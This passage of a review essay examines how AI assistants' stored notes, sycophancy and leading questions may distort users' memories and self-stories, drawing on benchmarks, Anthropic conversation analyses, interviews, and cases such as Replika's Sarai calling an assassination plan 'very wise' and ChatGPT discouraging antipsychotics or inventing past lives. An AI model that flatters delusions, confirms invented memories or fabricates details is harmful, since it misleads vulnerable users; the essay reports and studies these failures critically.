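The summaries probably worked because they gave the model the objection together with the opinion. They didn't simply include more text, since they were compressed about as much as the notes. For the woman, a note might read "User feels that her brother walked out on the family", while a summary might read "The user felt that her brother had walked out. The assistant pointed out that he had apologised." The summaries also did slightly better than Mem0's notes on a separate test of factual recall. But 12.8% is still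 about twice the rate with the whole conversation.

Under the second remedy, the assistant's messages carried the user's label, so the system often recorded the correction as something the user believed. Suppose an assistant suggests to the woman that her brother has been abandoning her all her life, and the system saves "User believes her brother has always abandoned her." The software has made a source-monitoring error. When the assistant later repeats the idea, it will attribute it to her, and she may think it was hers. A summary that recorded who said what would preserve the evidence that the idea came from the assistant.

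The conversations were artificial, and most people agree on the answers to the moral questions, which is often not true of family quarrels. Bensal and colleagues also expect their summaries to get worse as conversations accumulate, because they had no way to update old summaries that new information contradicted.

### Invented shared memories

Users can misremember earlier conversations too, and an assistant may then agree with them. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 200 of its 1,700 questions about assistants that overuse what they know about a person. In those 200, a simulated user referred to something they had never said. One asked, "Do you remember when I told you I studied abroad in Germany?" Another, who wanted to work in counselling, asked the assistant to remember them saying that counselling doesn't help people in the long run.

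A score of 100 meant that a model completely resisted the invented memory, and 0 meant that it fully went along with it. GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without a memory system and between 22 and 27 with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of the open model Qwen3 were already poor at rejecting invented memories without a memory system, scoring 26 to 37, and they scored 14 to 27 with one.

Hu and colleagues' choice of questions probably exaggerates how much memory systems worsen replies. Reviewers compared a model's replies with and without memory, and kept a question only if the reply with memory was worse. The models are also fairly old, and GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed only moderately well with human judgements. The selection is less likely to explain the low scores without memory, because if anything it favoured questions that models answered well without it.

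Across the benchmark, memory systems fetched notes even when none were relevant, and the models gave the notes more than twice as much weight as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Existing methods of filtering or condensing the notes improved overall scores by at most 20%, and the methods with the largest gains often made the assistant worse at using notes when it should.

Suppose the woman asks, "Remember when I told you my father slammed the door?" She never told the assistant that, and her father closed the door quietly. If the assistant agrees, she seems to have a record that supports her false memory. Luke, an AI diary, made a similar error when it presented invented details as memories of earlier conversations. An assistant that can search the full log could avoid the error by looking for the statement and telling her that it can't find it.

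### A wrong note is not a changed memory

None of these three studies tested a user's own memory. The person who asked for bands like Nirvana may dislike Nirvana and may have been choosing music for a friend's party. If so, ChatGPT's note is wrong, but the person still knows what music they like.

A wrong note can change someone's memory only if the system retrieves it, the assistant includes the error in a reply, and the person reads it, accepts it, and later remembers it as something that happened. The robbery experiment is evidence that people can accept such an error and later remember it as real, though only for a stranger's crime.

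An assistant with accurate notes can also influence memory. It could correctly record the early exit, the tiredness and the apology, and still ask the woman leading questions about how abandoned she felt. Someone who audited only the notes would find no errors and would miss the leading questions.

Donated chat histories could help researchers test whether errors in a system's stored notes affect users' memories. Researchers could look for notes that misstate what a user wrote and separate those that came up in later replies from those that never did. Then they could ask the users to describe the events again, without showing them the notes or the logs. If users were more likely to repeat the errors that had come up in replies than the errors that hadn't, this would suggest that the notes had affected their memories. The comparison would have to allow for how often each user talked about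 the subject, since notes on frequent subjects are more likely to come up.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer service, all from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model filtered out plainly irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest. The researchers used ratings and summaries to study private conversations without reading them.

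They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for this, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

| Category | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or provides fabricated information |
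| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong, such as whether they are a good person | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to it |
| Action distortion | The user regularly asks it what to do about significant matters | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind was much more common when people talked about their personal lives. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

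In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. The assistant most often endorsed claims about what somebody else thought or felt, for example that a partner was "clearly a narcissist". Claims about the user's own identity and abilities were also common. In most of these conversations, the distortion grew as the user built on the assistant's replies. Osler describes a similar process, in which a person and a chatbot develop a slanted account together.

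A later Anthropic study found more sycophancy in personal advice, though it used a different measure. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic kept about 639,000 from different users and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. A classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted on Willison's weblog, 2026). According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, so training can reduce the problem.

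### Ratings and regret

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic advice and shows the same tendency among ordinary users. But these users might have liked a less distorted reply even more, so the ratings don't show that the distortion itself pleased them.

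Some transcripts contained signs that a person had adopted a false belief or acted against their values, which the researchers call actualised disempowerment. In the December sample, they found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualised action distortion in 0.018%, and no actualised cases involving value judgements. They regard these rates as a lower limit because a user who regrets following the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

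The regrets were mostly about messages. In a cluster of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives texts that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many soon regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In a similar-sized cluster, people had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and some had ended relationships because of them. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Among rated interactions, conversations where someone had adopted a false belief got more thumbs up than average, while those with actualised action distortion, such as sending a drafted message and regretting it, got far fewer.

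The people who regretted their messages noticed what had happened and rejected it, so their cases don't fit self-narrative capture. Those who kept their new beliefs come closer, since they apparently saw no problem. But keeping a belief doesn't by itself show capture, because people also keep beliefs they have held for years.

The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss private troubles with Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

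### What a classifier cannot know

The ratings are uncertain. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" as agreement when a person chose "severe". Small error rates also matter because severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

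A classifier also has only the user's side of the story. If Claude tells a woman that her partner is abusive, that answer is accurate and possibly very useful if he is, but a serious distortion if he only forgot her birthday. The transcript could be the same in both cases. The classifier can check whether Claude was overconfident given what she wrote, but not what her partner did.

Above all, a single conversation doesn't show what a person believed before it or afterwards. Suppose an assistant suggests that a woman's brother has always abandoned her, and she replies, "You're right, he's always been like this." She may have thought so for twenty years, been half convinced after talking to her mother that afternoon, or never considered the idea until the assistant suggested it. She may also have typed the reply in anger and forgotten it by the next morning. The log would be identical in every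 case, but only the case where the assistant introduced the idea could be the start of self-narrative capture.

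## Interviews with users and reports of individual cases

Interviewers can ask people how they understood a chatbot's replies, which a chat log alone doesn't show. Doctors and courts sometimes reconstruct months of a person's life.

### Sixteen young adults in Norway

Kvietkute and Ness (2025), in *Encountering Generative AI*, interviewed eleven women and five men aged 20 to 25 about how they used ChatGPT. They recruited participants with posters on a large university campus and accepted only people who regularly used ChatGPT for reflection or other emotionally meaningful purposes. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The paper is a preprint and has not gone through peer review.

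Some participants directly asked ChatGPT to interpret their lives. One pasted in a 5,000-word autobiography and asked whether the patterns made sense. Another question was "Why do I always fall for unavailable partners?" This question assumes a pattern in the person's relationships, and any answer that explains the pattern also accepts that it exists.

Kvietkute and Ness describe four tensions in what people told them:

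- ChatGPT saved effort, but participants worried about losing skills and depth.
- It helped people get on with others, for example by softening a message that sounded too strict. But some also consulted it instead of a friend, because that was easier than bothering someone.
- Its interpretations could feel insightful, but participants doubted how much it could really know about them.
- It helped people think through decisions, but sometimes they just let it decide.

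Some participants in Kvietkute and Ness's study doubted ChatGPT's interpretations. One said it had pointed out new patterns, though some of the links were a stretch. Another said, "It always tries to find links, even when they might not be there." Some dismissed its sympathy as fake. Kvietkute and Ness conclude that people valued the interpretations for making them think, whether or not the interpretations were true. The participants' resistance was mild, and the paper quotes nobody who rejected a particular interpretation and worked out a different one.

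Most participants fell somewhere between taking the AI's advice and letting it decide. "I ask it to lay out the arguments, but I still decide," said one. Another said, "Sometimes I just do what it says." But these remarks are about decisions such as choosing a university or a political party, which people know they are making. Someone who comes to believe that they always fall for unavailable partners may not notice any moment of choice, so it is harder to tell whether the conclusion was theirs or the AI's.

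The posters also attracted people who knew they used ChatGPT to reflect on their lives. A woman who only wanted help wording messages to her brother, but picked up an interpretation of him from ChatGPT, probably wouldn't have volunteered.

### Chatbots modelled on the dead

In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked for at least a month to a chatbot that imitated someone who had died. Twenty of them were mourning a parent or grandparent.

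Users largely shaped these chatbots by choosing what to tell them. One woman entered warm memories of her grandmother, along with some regrets and illnesses, but left out anything she considered a family shame. Another corrected her chatbot when it didn't sound like her father. She also said she would gradually forget his stern side, because she didn't want him "to become like that." The chatbots then repeated the chosen memories, and one user felt that this had strengthened her vague ones. However, mourners often idealise the dead without any chatbot, and the study had no comparison group.

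The woman who had left out the family shame later showed her chatbot an old photograph. Speaking as her grandmother, it replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. She had no memory of this and wondered whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up. The only person likely to know was dead. The chatbot spoke as the relative, whereas in the mall experiments a false story seemed to come from one.

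She still doubted the scarf when she was interviewed, so she had not formed a false memory by then. Li and Lan describe a later stage in which invented memories blur with real ones, but their main evidence is the scarf, and they relied on people's recollections rather than following anyone over time.

Many users were wary. One feared getting hurt again if he came to treat the chatbot as his dead friend. Another had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and talking to the chatbot felt like being forgiven. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel better. The chatbots' factual mistakes also reminded people that they were talking to software. A more accurate chatbot would give fewer reminders, and anything it still made up would be harder to spot.

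### Photographs that people change on purpose

In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026), 12 people in Australia edited photographs from their own lives by typing instructions to an AI image editor, then discussed the results. The photographs were taken about one, five and ten years earlier.

Participants mostly wanted a picture to match what the researchers call "felt memory", meaning how they had experienced the event. One woman remembered unbearable heat on a day that looked overcast in the photograph, so she added sunshine. Another asked the editor to tidy balloons that spelled a birthday greeting. The editor misspelled the greeting, but she said the new picture was closer to what she saw when she first opened the door, before some of the letters fell down. She may well be right, since the camera recorded only a later moment. Most participants accepted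 changes to the surroundings but not to faces, and one said an altered face was like "looking at another person."

All 12 participants said that editing photos made them notice new details or associations, though nobody checked whether these were accurate. Eight also worried that it could change their memories. One woman had swapped hats with a friend on a trip, and had the editor put her own hat back on her. She then realised that if she kept the new picture, she might forget the swap. When she removed a crowd from another photograph, the editor also deleted the pier by which she recognised the place.

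These people knew that the pictures weren't real because they had just changed them. In ten years they may still have the pictures but not remember editing them. This worry is reasonable because edited images have produced false memories in experiments, but Wu and colleagues did not test anyone's memory.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent the previous three weeks talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. His case is the main one in Osler's paper.

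Much of Chail's story was in place before he met Sarai. The judge who sentenced him said in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) that Chail conceived the plan earlier that year, mainly as revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre. Chail later said he began to believe he was a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*, at about the time the army turned him down in April. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. He also said he had been in contact since childhood with four figures, three male and one female, whom he thought of as angels.

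Sarai encouraged him in some of the chat extracts, but not in all of them. On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. When he said on 11 December that he would probably die, it replied that his purpose was to live. Two days later he asked if he was mad or delusional, and it said it didn't think so. When he said he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered "that's very wise" and said he could do it "even if she's at Windsor", according to a court report in The Journal (2023). On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but agreed that they would be united in death.

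How much this influenced him can only be inferred. One psychiatrist, who had treated him in hospital, thought that loneliness and depression made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist doubted that he was psychotic, but agreed that the chatbot may have strengthened his intentions. Hilliard found that he was psychotic by Christmas Day, but that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Sarai therefore probably reinforced a plan he already had.

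Chail also credited Sarai with helping to end the plan. He told police that he gave himself up after remembering, in the castle grounds, that it had said his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this account. Chail had therefore found support for two opposite stories about himself in the same three weeks of conversation.

His view of his past also seems to have changed. The day after his arrest, he told doctors that Sarai, the companion he had created that month, was the same person as the female voice he had heard as a child. The chatbot doesn't suggest this in the extracts that Hilliard quotes, so it may have been entirely his own idea.

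Even Chail's journal is uncertain evidence. It dates the plan to his schooldays, but he wrote in it that he would "remove the parts of me lying", and Hilliard noted that he may have rewritten entries to fit a particular story. Chail later said his early accounts had exaggerated how long he had planned the attack.

### Two hospital patients

A man in his thirties came to a British emergency department after a week of strange behaviour. He had no psychiatric history, but had taken about ten grams of dried magic mushrooms as well as ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and had slept about five hours in six nights. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) quote his conversation with ChatGPT from this period.

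One user described a spiritual awakening, and the chatbot took up the idea, telling him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it said he was not broken but expanding. After he reached the hospital, it told him his awakening could look like mania or psychosis to people who didn't know the full context. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug at first and said advice from a chatbot had influenced him. But the chatbot had also told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

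The chatbot clearly reframed symptoms of illness as signs of insight, but Shah and Morrin call its contribution to his illness speculative and consider the drugs the more likely cause. They found no sign in the transcript that he had asked for such supportive answers, though he may have done so in a chat they didn't see. He recovered over the next two months or so, and described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis."

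Shah and Morrin also mention an earlier case, which Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues reported in *You're Not Crazy* (2025). A medical professional with depression, anxiety and ADHD came to believe that she was in contact with a dead relative through ChatGPT. According to UCSF (2026), where doctors treated her, the relative was her brother, and she had several risk factors for psychosis but had never had it before. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes how the chatbot's replies became more affirming over one night. The chatbot mentioned "digital resurrection tools" and told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

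Her delusions went away after hospital treatment with antipsychotic medication. Three months later she became psychotic again, after stopping the medication, restarting prescription stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Any of the three could have contributed, and the case can't show how much each did.

### Invented pasts and forgotten abuse

Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, already believed in past lives when she asked ChatGPT how long they had been working together. It said a year and a half, but added that they had been "building worlds" for much longer. She describes what followed in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, and she gave the broadcaster hundreds of pages of chat logs. ChatGPT told her that she was at least 12,000 years old, had been an Egyptian priestess and a French cabaret singer, and would meet Aven, her soulmate from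 those lives. She asked several times whether Aven was real, and ChatGPT insisted that Aven was.

In the logs, a chatbot supplies the content of someone's past, which doesn't happen in the Chail extracts or the published quotations from the hospital cases. But this isn't quite self-narrative capture, because Small always knew that the past lives came from the chatbot, though she didn't realise it had made them up.

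A search found no reliable report of a chatbot suggesting to someone that they had forgotten abuse. The closest case is that of Chad Nicholls of Ohio, who is also in the CBS News report. He asked ChatGPT for parenting advice, and the conversation turned to his own childhood trauma. He thought he was healing, then spent six months and a lot of money on a therapy chatbot that never worked. Nothing in the report suggests that he had forgotten the trauma or that ChatGPT had invented it.

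The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring. Nadean Cool's lawsuit over her false memories ended 11 years after she first saw her psychiatrist. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so any similar cases may not have come to light yet.

### Why cases can't give rates or causes

These cases became known because somebody went to hospital, to court or to a journalist. Case reports leave out uneventful uses, such as a man asking ChatGPT about his divorce and feeling slightly better. Collecting cases doesn't correct this bias. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review, also includes an expert letter and another review among its "cases", so the number of entries is not the number of patients.

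Shah and Morrin note that OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But this figure includes people who would have been ill anyway. If 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, whether or not they use AI, that would be 160,000 people among 800 million users, and many of them would have been talking to a chatbot in the weeks before. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would need to compare similar people who use them more and less.

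### Changes that people can't report

People interviewed about whether AI has changed how they see their lives can only describe the changes they have noticed. A woman who resists her chatbot's interpretations and a woman who has absorbed them may both sincerely say that they make up their own minds. Li and Lan's interview guide included a question about whether the chatbot had subtly influenced the person's memories of the deceased. A "no" to that question is very weak evidence that the memories were unaffected, though a "yes" is more informative.

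In several of the cases, people found out that something was wrong only because of something outside the conversation. Small's delusion ended when she waited for Aven in a bookshop and nobody came. Nicholls saw a television report about a man with a similar story. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl to whom a chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her parents discovered this when they took away her phone and found thousands of messages.

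Known cases therefore probably overrepresent claims that reality can easily disprove. Someone waiting in a bookshop for a person who doesn't exist will see that nobody comes, but a woman who believes that her brother has always abandoned her can tell herself that he came to Christmas dinner out of duty. There may also be no obvious moment when her belief changes. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards questionable beliefs over days or weeks, and says that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point.

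People can also blame a chatbot too much. The man in the British hospital later said that technology had amplified his psychosis, but by then staff had taught him about the limits of AI advice and his partner wanted him to stop using ChatGPT. His new account is probably more accurate than his earlier story of an awakening, but other people helped shape it too. Small, who now helps run a support group, thinks that many members' delusions began when ChatGPT became able to refer to all past conversations. She may be right, but OpenAI also withdrew an unusually sycophantic update the same month, and people who compare their stories may come to agree on an explanation.

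Interviewers could partly solve this problem by testing people as well as asking them. With the woman's permission, they could take ten statements about her brother that she wrote in her old conversations and ten that the assistant wrote, reword them all in the same plain style, and ask her which were hers. If she claimed many of the assistant's statements but rarely attributed her own to it, she would have lost track of where part of her story came from, even if she had just told the interviewer that nothing had changed.

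## Safeguards and how well they have been tested

People who can't tell which parts of their story came from an assistant can't protect it just by being careful, so much depends on how the assistant asks questions, what it saves and what it shows. Police have long faced a similar problem, because a badly worded question can distort a witness's memory, which may be the only evidence of a crime. Their interviewing methods are the best-tested safeguard available, though researchers have mostly tested them on memories of staged events rather than of people's own lives.

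### Questions that don't supply the answer

A leading question contains information the person hasn't given, or hints at the answer the interviewer wants. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, list five types of question from the guidance on interviewing children. The table applies them to the birthday dinner:

| Type | Example | Usual effect |
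|---|---|---|
| Invitation | "Tell me everything that happened at the dinner." | The longest and most accurate answers |
| Cued invitation | "You mentioned a message. Tell me more about that." | More detail, still in the person's own words |
| Directive | "When did he leave?" | Shorter answers, generally accurate |
| Option-posing | "Was he angry with you or with your father?" | Very short answers, with a risk of guessing |
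| Suggestive | "It must have hurt when he walked out again." | The highest risk of false details |

Interviewers should rely on open-ended invitations, ask directive questions only to fill gaps, and avoid suggestive questions. Suggestive questions can sound kind, so an assistant trained to be supportive might well ask them.

The cognitive interview adds ways of helping people remember more. According to *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, its original version had four techniques:

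1. The witness reports everything, including details that seem trivial.
2. The witness mentally returns to the scene, recalling the surroundings and how they felt.
3. The witness goes through the events in a different order.
4. The witness describes the events from another person's perspective.

The surroundings and mood of an event can cue memories of other details. The interviewer mostly listens. Studies cited by Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, found that the method can produce up to 40% more information than a standard police interview without reducing accuracy. But it takes a long time, and interviewers find it hard to keep quiet, interrupting after two to ten seconds on average.

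Asking a witness to mentally return to the scene is a lot like the guided imagery that produced false memories in therapy. But the witness pictures an event that certainly took place, and the interviewer tells them not to guess. An assistant loses that protection if it asks a user to picture the first time somebody abandoned them, because nobody knows whether this ever happened.

### Chatbots as interviewers

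Minhas and colleagues built part of the cognitive interview into a chatbot. They showed 127 people a video of under two minutes in which a man pressed a colleague for a date and hinted that it would help her get promoted. Participants then described the incident as if it had happened to them, using one of four tools. The first was a single open question, the second was a questionnaire based on the cognitive interview, and the third was a basic chatbot that asked the same questions as the questionnaire, one at a time. The fourth, a chatbot with follow-ups, picked out key words from people's answers and asked about them, with prompts such as "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike."

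| Tool | Correct details | Extra descriptive details | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Questionnaire | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Basic chatbot | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot with follow-ups | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The chatbot with follow-ups produced about four more correct details than the single question, which was the only significant difference in correct details. Minhas and colleagues write that it had this lead over the other tools generally, but it beat the questionnaire by just 1.2. Its clearest advantage was in descriptive details, where it significantly outdid all three other tools.

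The accuracy results are more relevant to the design of assistants. About 92% of what people reported was correct with either the single question or the chatbot with follow-ups, compared with 87% with the questionnaire. A fixed list of questions may push people to report things they barely noticed, while a follow-up question, such as one about Mike, is based on what they have already said.

The study tested only immediate recall, and nobody tried to mislead the participants. It had no human interviewer for comparison. A company connected with a chatbot for reporting harassment paid for the study, and one of the three researchers had co-created that chatbot. The interviewing chatbot followed a script, so unlike today's assistants, it could not invent details such as a tattoo or a slammed door.

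Language models can follow rules for asking questions, but not reliably. Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions for 40 children aged six to eight who had watched a short video, and a researcher read the questions aloud. Untrained adults interviewed another 38 children. ChatGPT and the adults asked recommended types of question equally often. Children asked ChatGPT's questions gave less false information overall, but not less per question, apparently because ChatGPT asked fewer questions.

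In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), an AI interviewer told to ask one question at a time still asked several in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared ten interviews by a language model with six by clinicians. A larger share of the model's questions invited people to elaborate (41% compared with 27%, with wide margins of error). But the model also filled in answers on topics that had never come up, 2.5 times as often per session as the clinicians did.

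All of these filled-in answers were that the person did *not* have the characteristic, and 95% of the model's were right. That is a fairly safe guess on a psychiatric checklist, presumably because most people lack most symptoms. In a family story, the same assumption could turn "she hasn't mentioned an apology" into "he didn't apologise".

### A guided GPT for witnesses

Zhou and colleagues tested whether giving an AI assistant better instructions protects the memories of adults who write with it. They had 28 people watch a silent 36-second security video of an apparent robbery. Fifteen minutes later, participants wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. Thirteen used its default version, and the other fifteen used a version with instructions taken from police guidance. This version asked about things the witness had already mentioned, without suggesting answers. For example, it could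 ask what colour a vehicle was, but not whether it was red.

An hour later, both groups averaged 24.2 out of 50 on a factual test. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unsure", and someone who guessed yes or no every time would score about 25, so the test may have been too hard to show whether the guidance helped.

The default group did judge the intruder more harshly than the guided group, scoring 8.2 compared with 10.0 (higher scores meant a more favourable view). That fits the worry that an unguided assistant strengthens people's first impressions. But the difference was only just significant, and the researchers compared the groups on four measures of this kind. With four independent measures, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

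The experiment had no group without GPT and no memory test before the writing, so we can't tell whether either version helped or harmed anyone's memory. The interviews afterwards are more useful. Default GPT asked one person whether the intruder had an accomplice as a lookout. People noticed when it added sounds to the silent video, but they were less sure when it supplied the colour of someone's clothes or the number of people present, and tended to blame their own memory. One participant kept some details that GPT may have added, explaining, "I just didn't know how to correct it". A user of the guided version liked that it never asked about things that weren't there.

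In *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, an article from the University of Portsmouth, researchers say their ongoing work shows that sycophantic AI systems, which validate and elaborate on people's accounts, make recall less accurate. They give no figures, so the result is worth following but can't yet be relied on.

### Warnings and corrections

Warnings are easy to add, and companies already use them. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the disclaimer that ChatGPT shows its users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In their first experiment, most of the 603 participants read a one-sided article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The disclaimer had no measurable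 effect on how closely people's later answers followed the article. A longer warning, shown before the article, explained that AI systems repeat human biases and make things up. It reduced people's trust in AI in general, but not the influence of this article.

In the second experiment, with 620 people, the article cited invented experts and statistics. Some participants then read a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the case against the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence (*d* = 0.36). An advance warning that discredited AI had a smaller effect, which was not significant (*d* = 0.25). Only people who received both gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the false arguments. Spearing and colleagues point out that the correction did not do significantly better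 than the warning, so it would be premature to conclude that only corrections work.

General distrust may not help much because it doesn't tell people which sentence is wrong. The labels on the false accident summary and on sycophantic chatbots failed in a similar way. A correction does identify the error, but it has to come from someone who knows the truth. Economists can criticise trickle-down economics, but only three or four people know how the birthday dinner ended. The experiments also measured opinions a few minutes after reading, not memories.

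For memory, the evidence on warnings is better than these results suggest. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay found that telling people afterwards that they had received misinformation reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its size on average. Such a warning is much more specific than a standing disclaimer because it concerns a particular text that did contain false details. An assistant could do something similar whenever it finds a mistake in its own notes: "Last week I said your brother hadn't apologised. That was my error. You had told me that he sent a message." It can't do this for mistakes it hasn't found, and repeatedly telling people that memory is unreliable could make them doubt true memories.

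Warnings also require people to resist an influence they tend to underestimate. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four products, including a dog leash and garbage bags, as they read Amazon customers' reviews and an AI summary. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones.

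The order mattered most, because whatever people read first anchored their judgement. The customers' reviews could later shift an opinion based on the summary, but not the other way round. Judging garbage bags is very different from recalling family history, and people may resist a summary of their own lives much more firmly. Still, the result suggests a simple precaution of letting people read their own words before they see the assistant's version.

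### The person's own account first

An assistant could also ask for the person's own account before saying anything about the events. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested a similar idea with 90 mock witnesses. Ten minutes after the event, a third gave a brief account to an interviewer, a third gave one to a chatbot that asked similar questions, and the rest gave none. A week later, everyone had a full interview.

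Those who had talked to the chatbot recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to a person and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. Accuracy was 89%, 90% and 85% respectively. So a short, neutral conversation with a chatbot soon after an event can strengthen memory considerably. Dando and Adam also report that an early account reduced the number of invented details, but their table shows no reduction, so that claim needs checking.

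Nobody in that experiment received false information, and other research conflicts on whether giving an early account protects against it. In 2009, the psychologists Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that people who had recalled a television episode before hearing a misleading summary were more likely to report the false details later. But in 2012, Fiona Gabbert and her co-workers found that witnesses who first completed a detailed written interview resisted misleading information better. An assistant that asks for a person's account first may therefore help their memory without helping them resist false information.

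The early account would have another use even if it gave no protection at all. Someone could compare later versions with it.

### Designs for keeping a record

Several proposals would make that comparison easier, or keep an assistant's ideas from passing for the user's:

| Design | What it is for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first account word for word, with its date | The person can see what they said before the assistant replied | It stores private material that a partner or a court might obtain |
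| Store facts apart from interpretations | "He left at nine" doesn't turn into "he abandoned me" | Words such as "walked out" are partly both |
| Record who suggested each interpretation | The assistant doesn't attribute its own ideas to the user | People may not care where a convincing idea came from |
| Offer rival readings | One explanation doesn't win by default | Three theories are tiresome when someone wants comfort, and treating them as equal is unfair if one is plainly right |
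| Show what changed between versions | A missing apology becomes visible | It shows that the story changed, not which version is true |
| Let the user correct or delete notes | The person can fix mistakes | Nobody can correct notes they never see, and a user can delete inconvenient facts |

No experiment described here tests whether any of these six designs protects a person's memory or self-narrative. Two have indirect support from tests on language models. Summaries that recorded the assistant's objections as well as the user's opinion made later answers less sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues also gave models notes in which the user held the *correct* view. On moral questions that the models had got wrong without notes, the models switched to the right answer 72 to 87% of the time. So if the woman corrects a note about her brother, the assistant's replies will probably change, but these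 tests don't show whether her own story would change too.

Keeping a dated record is at least technically easy. The interviewing chatbot that Minhas and colleagues tested could save each statement as a time-stamped document that nobody could alter.

### The dinner conversation, before and after

Suppose the assistant has none of these safeguards. The woman writes that she is still annoyed about the birthday dinner, although her brother said he was tired and has since apologised by message. "I'm so sorry he walked out on you like that," the assistant replies. "How long has he been making you feel abandoned?" She hadn't thought of it that way, but replies, "I suppose he's always been a bit like that." The assistant saves the note "User's brother has always abandoned her."

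With the safeguards, the assistant answers the same message, "That sounds annoying. Tell me about the evening from the start, in whatever detail you like. If you don't remember something, just say so." She describes the meal, the quiet door and the cake. "You mentioned a message," it says. "What did he write?" She looks it up and copies it in. Then she asks, "Why does he always do this?"

"I only know about this one evening, and only from you," the assistant replies. "He may have been as tired as he said, he may find these dinners difficult, or they may matter less to him than to you. Do any of these fit what you know about him, or none?" She says she isn't sure. The assistant's note, which has her own account attached, reads: "She says her brother left early, said he was tired and apologised the next day. She feels annoyed. The assistant suggested three explanations, and she has not chosen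 one."

At Christmas, she writes that her brother walked out of the birthday dinner. The assistant could reply, "In November you wrote that he left early because he was tired, and that he apologised. Do you see it differently now?" She may have good reason to, for example if her father has since told her there was a row in the hall. The assistant would then add this to the record as something her father told her, without replacing the first account.

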